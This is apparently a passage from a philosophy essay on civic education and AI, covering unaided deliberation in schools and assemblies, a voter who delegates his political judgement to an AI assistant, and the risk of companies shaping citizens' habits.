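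According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education*, most social scientists who study civic education now believe that discussing controversial issues, taking practical action and reflecting on it can influence students. The trials in which students did worse after practising with AI give a reason to have students do some of this work without it. But that inference combines evidence from different subjects. A school system could test it directly by choosing at random which schools teach these lessons without AI, then asking former pupils a few years later to judge unfamiliar candidates.

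Many pupils would rather use AI, but for that hour they can't. A rule like this would fail the choice-preserving test if it applied to Ruth. It is easier to defend for children, because it develops the judgement they will later need to make their own choices. Brighouse's condition would require a further lesson, in which pupils discuss whether the school is right to make them work unaided and are free to conclude that it isn't.

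### Meetings where people argue for themselves

The council could also reserve some meetings for residents to argue with each other without AI. They might use AI beforehand to understand the library's budget, then put their devices away for the meeting. Tom could still use a translation tool if he needed one. The rule would resemble the restrictions on jurors, who have to reach a verdict by talking to each other.

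Ravi and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed citizens' assemblies improve the quality and consistency of participants' opinions. Nobody seems to have compared assemblies that allow AI in the discussion with ones that don't, so the case for keeping it out rests mostly on the argument that people need practice at deliberating.

Assemblies also reach few people. If Ruth's town of 10,000 adults held five assemblies a year with 50 members each, each adult would get a place about once in 40 years. That is too little practice to maintain a skill, although members may pass on some of what they learn. School, residents' and union meetings happen far more often, so the same rule might do more good there.

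If attendance is voluntary, the rule restricts choice very little, because people can stay away and can use AI for everything else. A council would restrict choice much more if it made attendance compulsory, as states do with jury service, or refused to hear anyone who couldn't attend.

### A voter who delegates everything

The hardest case is someone who understands the risks and wants to delegate anyway. Suppose Ruth's colleague Daniel finds politics miserable. He has read the arguments about lost judgement and would still rather spend the time gardening. He tells his assistant to make every political judgement for him, and he votes as it advises.

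If Daniel didn't vote, most liberal societies would leave him alone, and he would add no mistaken vote to the result. If he followed a party's advice, nobody would think it strange. In Australia, parties hand out cards outside polling places that show supporters how to fill in the ballot. But a party gives its advice in public, where rivals can criticise it, and voters can punish the party if the advice turns out badly. Nobody else sees what Daniel's assistant tells him, and voters can't hold anyone accountable for it at the next election.

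The difference also affects his neighbours. Suppose 1,000 of the town's 10,000 voters are like Daniel. If they stay at home, the other 9,000 decide. If they follow two rival parties and split 550 to 450, they add 100 votes to one side's margin. If they all use the same AI model without giving it instructions and get the same answer, they add 1,000 votes to one side, enough to reverse the others' decision if its margin is below 1,000. If they tell their assistants what they care about, the answers should differ more, and the effect on the margin will be closer to that of following parties.

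On the choice-preserving reading, the assistant respects Daniel's autonomy by doing as he asks. The capacity-protecting reading implies that the assistant fails to respect his autonomy if years of obedience leave him unable to judge, even though he chose this knowingly. But if it refuses, it overrides a considered decision to protect his ability to make such decisions.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because that would give up all later freedom. Daniel's decision is far less drastic, because he can reverse it at the next election. It begins to resemble Mill's case only if he loses the ability to tell when he should reverse it. The assistant could therefore do what he asks but tell him plainly how it chose. Before each election, it could also show him one contest where the decision was close and ask if he still wants to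 delegate, which he could confirm in ten seconds.

A law against what Daniel does would be illiberal, and it would be useless because a secret ballot prevents anyone from checking how he reached his choice. His neighbours can still think he is doing less than his share. By Galston's standard, citizens should be able to judge the people who govern them, and Daniel is relying on others to do it. A town can easily cope with a few residents like him, as it does with people who never vote, but it has good reason to worry if most residents become like him.

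### Reaching the people who need it

Voluntary measures may mainly help people who are already capable. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that the university students in their study probably started with above-average political knowledge and experience of deliberation. A resident who turns on a questioning setting is probably more interested in politics than one who doesn't.

Suppose the setting adds 10 points to a user's civic skill. If 60% of interested residents and 10% of uninterested ones use it, the interested group gains 6 points on average and the uninterested group gains 1. A compulsory school lesson worth only 4 points would help the uninterested group four times as much as the setting does, and would leave the gap between the groups unchanged. But the lesson restricts choice more, so the measures that liberals find easiest to accept may also miss the people who need them most.

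This is a reason not to rely on voluntary measures alone, though they are still worth keeping because interested residents who judge the council well also protect everyone else. Assemblies could choose their members by lottery and pay them, so that Tom could afford to miss a shift. Groups that people join for other reasons can help too. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady found that people with little education or money who came to American churches to worship also got practice there in running meetings and speaking in public.

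### The danger of misuse

Anyone with the power to shape citizens may abuse it. Galston wrote that civic education needs a "nobler, moralizing history" with "a pantheon of heroes", although careful research would probably support less flattering accounts. Brighouse objects that pupils who have been misled can't give informed consent to their government. He adds that people who discover the true history may come to despise the institutions that depended on the false one.

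Partisans can also compete to control civic lessons. In *Against Civic Schooling*, Murphy (2013) describes the dispute that followed when an American teachers' union published material on the moral lessons of the September 11 attacks. Murphy argues that imposing partisan ideas of civic virtue on pupils violates the trust that good public schools depend on.

If schools and governments leave citizens' habits alone, however, companies will still influence those habits, perhaps with no aim beyond keeping their customers. *Confronting race through Rawls’s political philosophy* (2025) quotes Rawls's claim that principles of justice help "to form the social world in which our character" first develops. An AI assistant's defaults are now part of that world too.

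Liberal societies have some experience of limiting this kind of power. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1925 that a state could not force all children into public schools, and in 1943 that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. A state may therefore teach its values but may not make children profess them. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues that state-sponsored schools should not all follow one approach, and that reasonable parents should be able to choose the worldview in which their children learn. Such variety offers AI users less protection, because a handful of companies supply most assistants.

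The safest measures train people to reach conclusions without choosing the conclusions for them, and researchers can partly check whether a measure does this. Suppose a course teaches residents to judge the library plan. If people on both sides get better at explaining each other's reasons, the course is probably working. If nearly everyone ends up agreeing with the course's sponsor, that is a warning sign, though not proof of misuse, because people who learn more sometimes change their minds. Researchers should also test whether participants can find a real fault in something the sponsor has done. A company that offers civic training through its AI assistant should let outsiders test whether the people it trains can find real faults in the company's own conduct.
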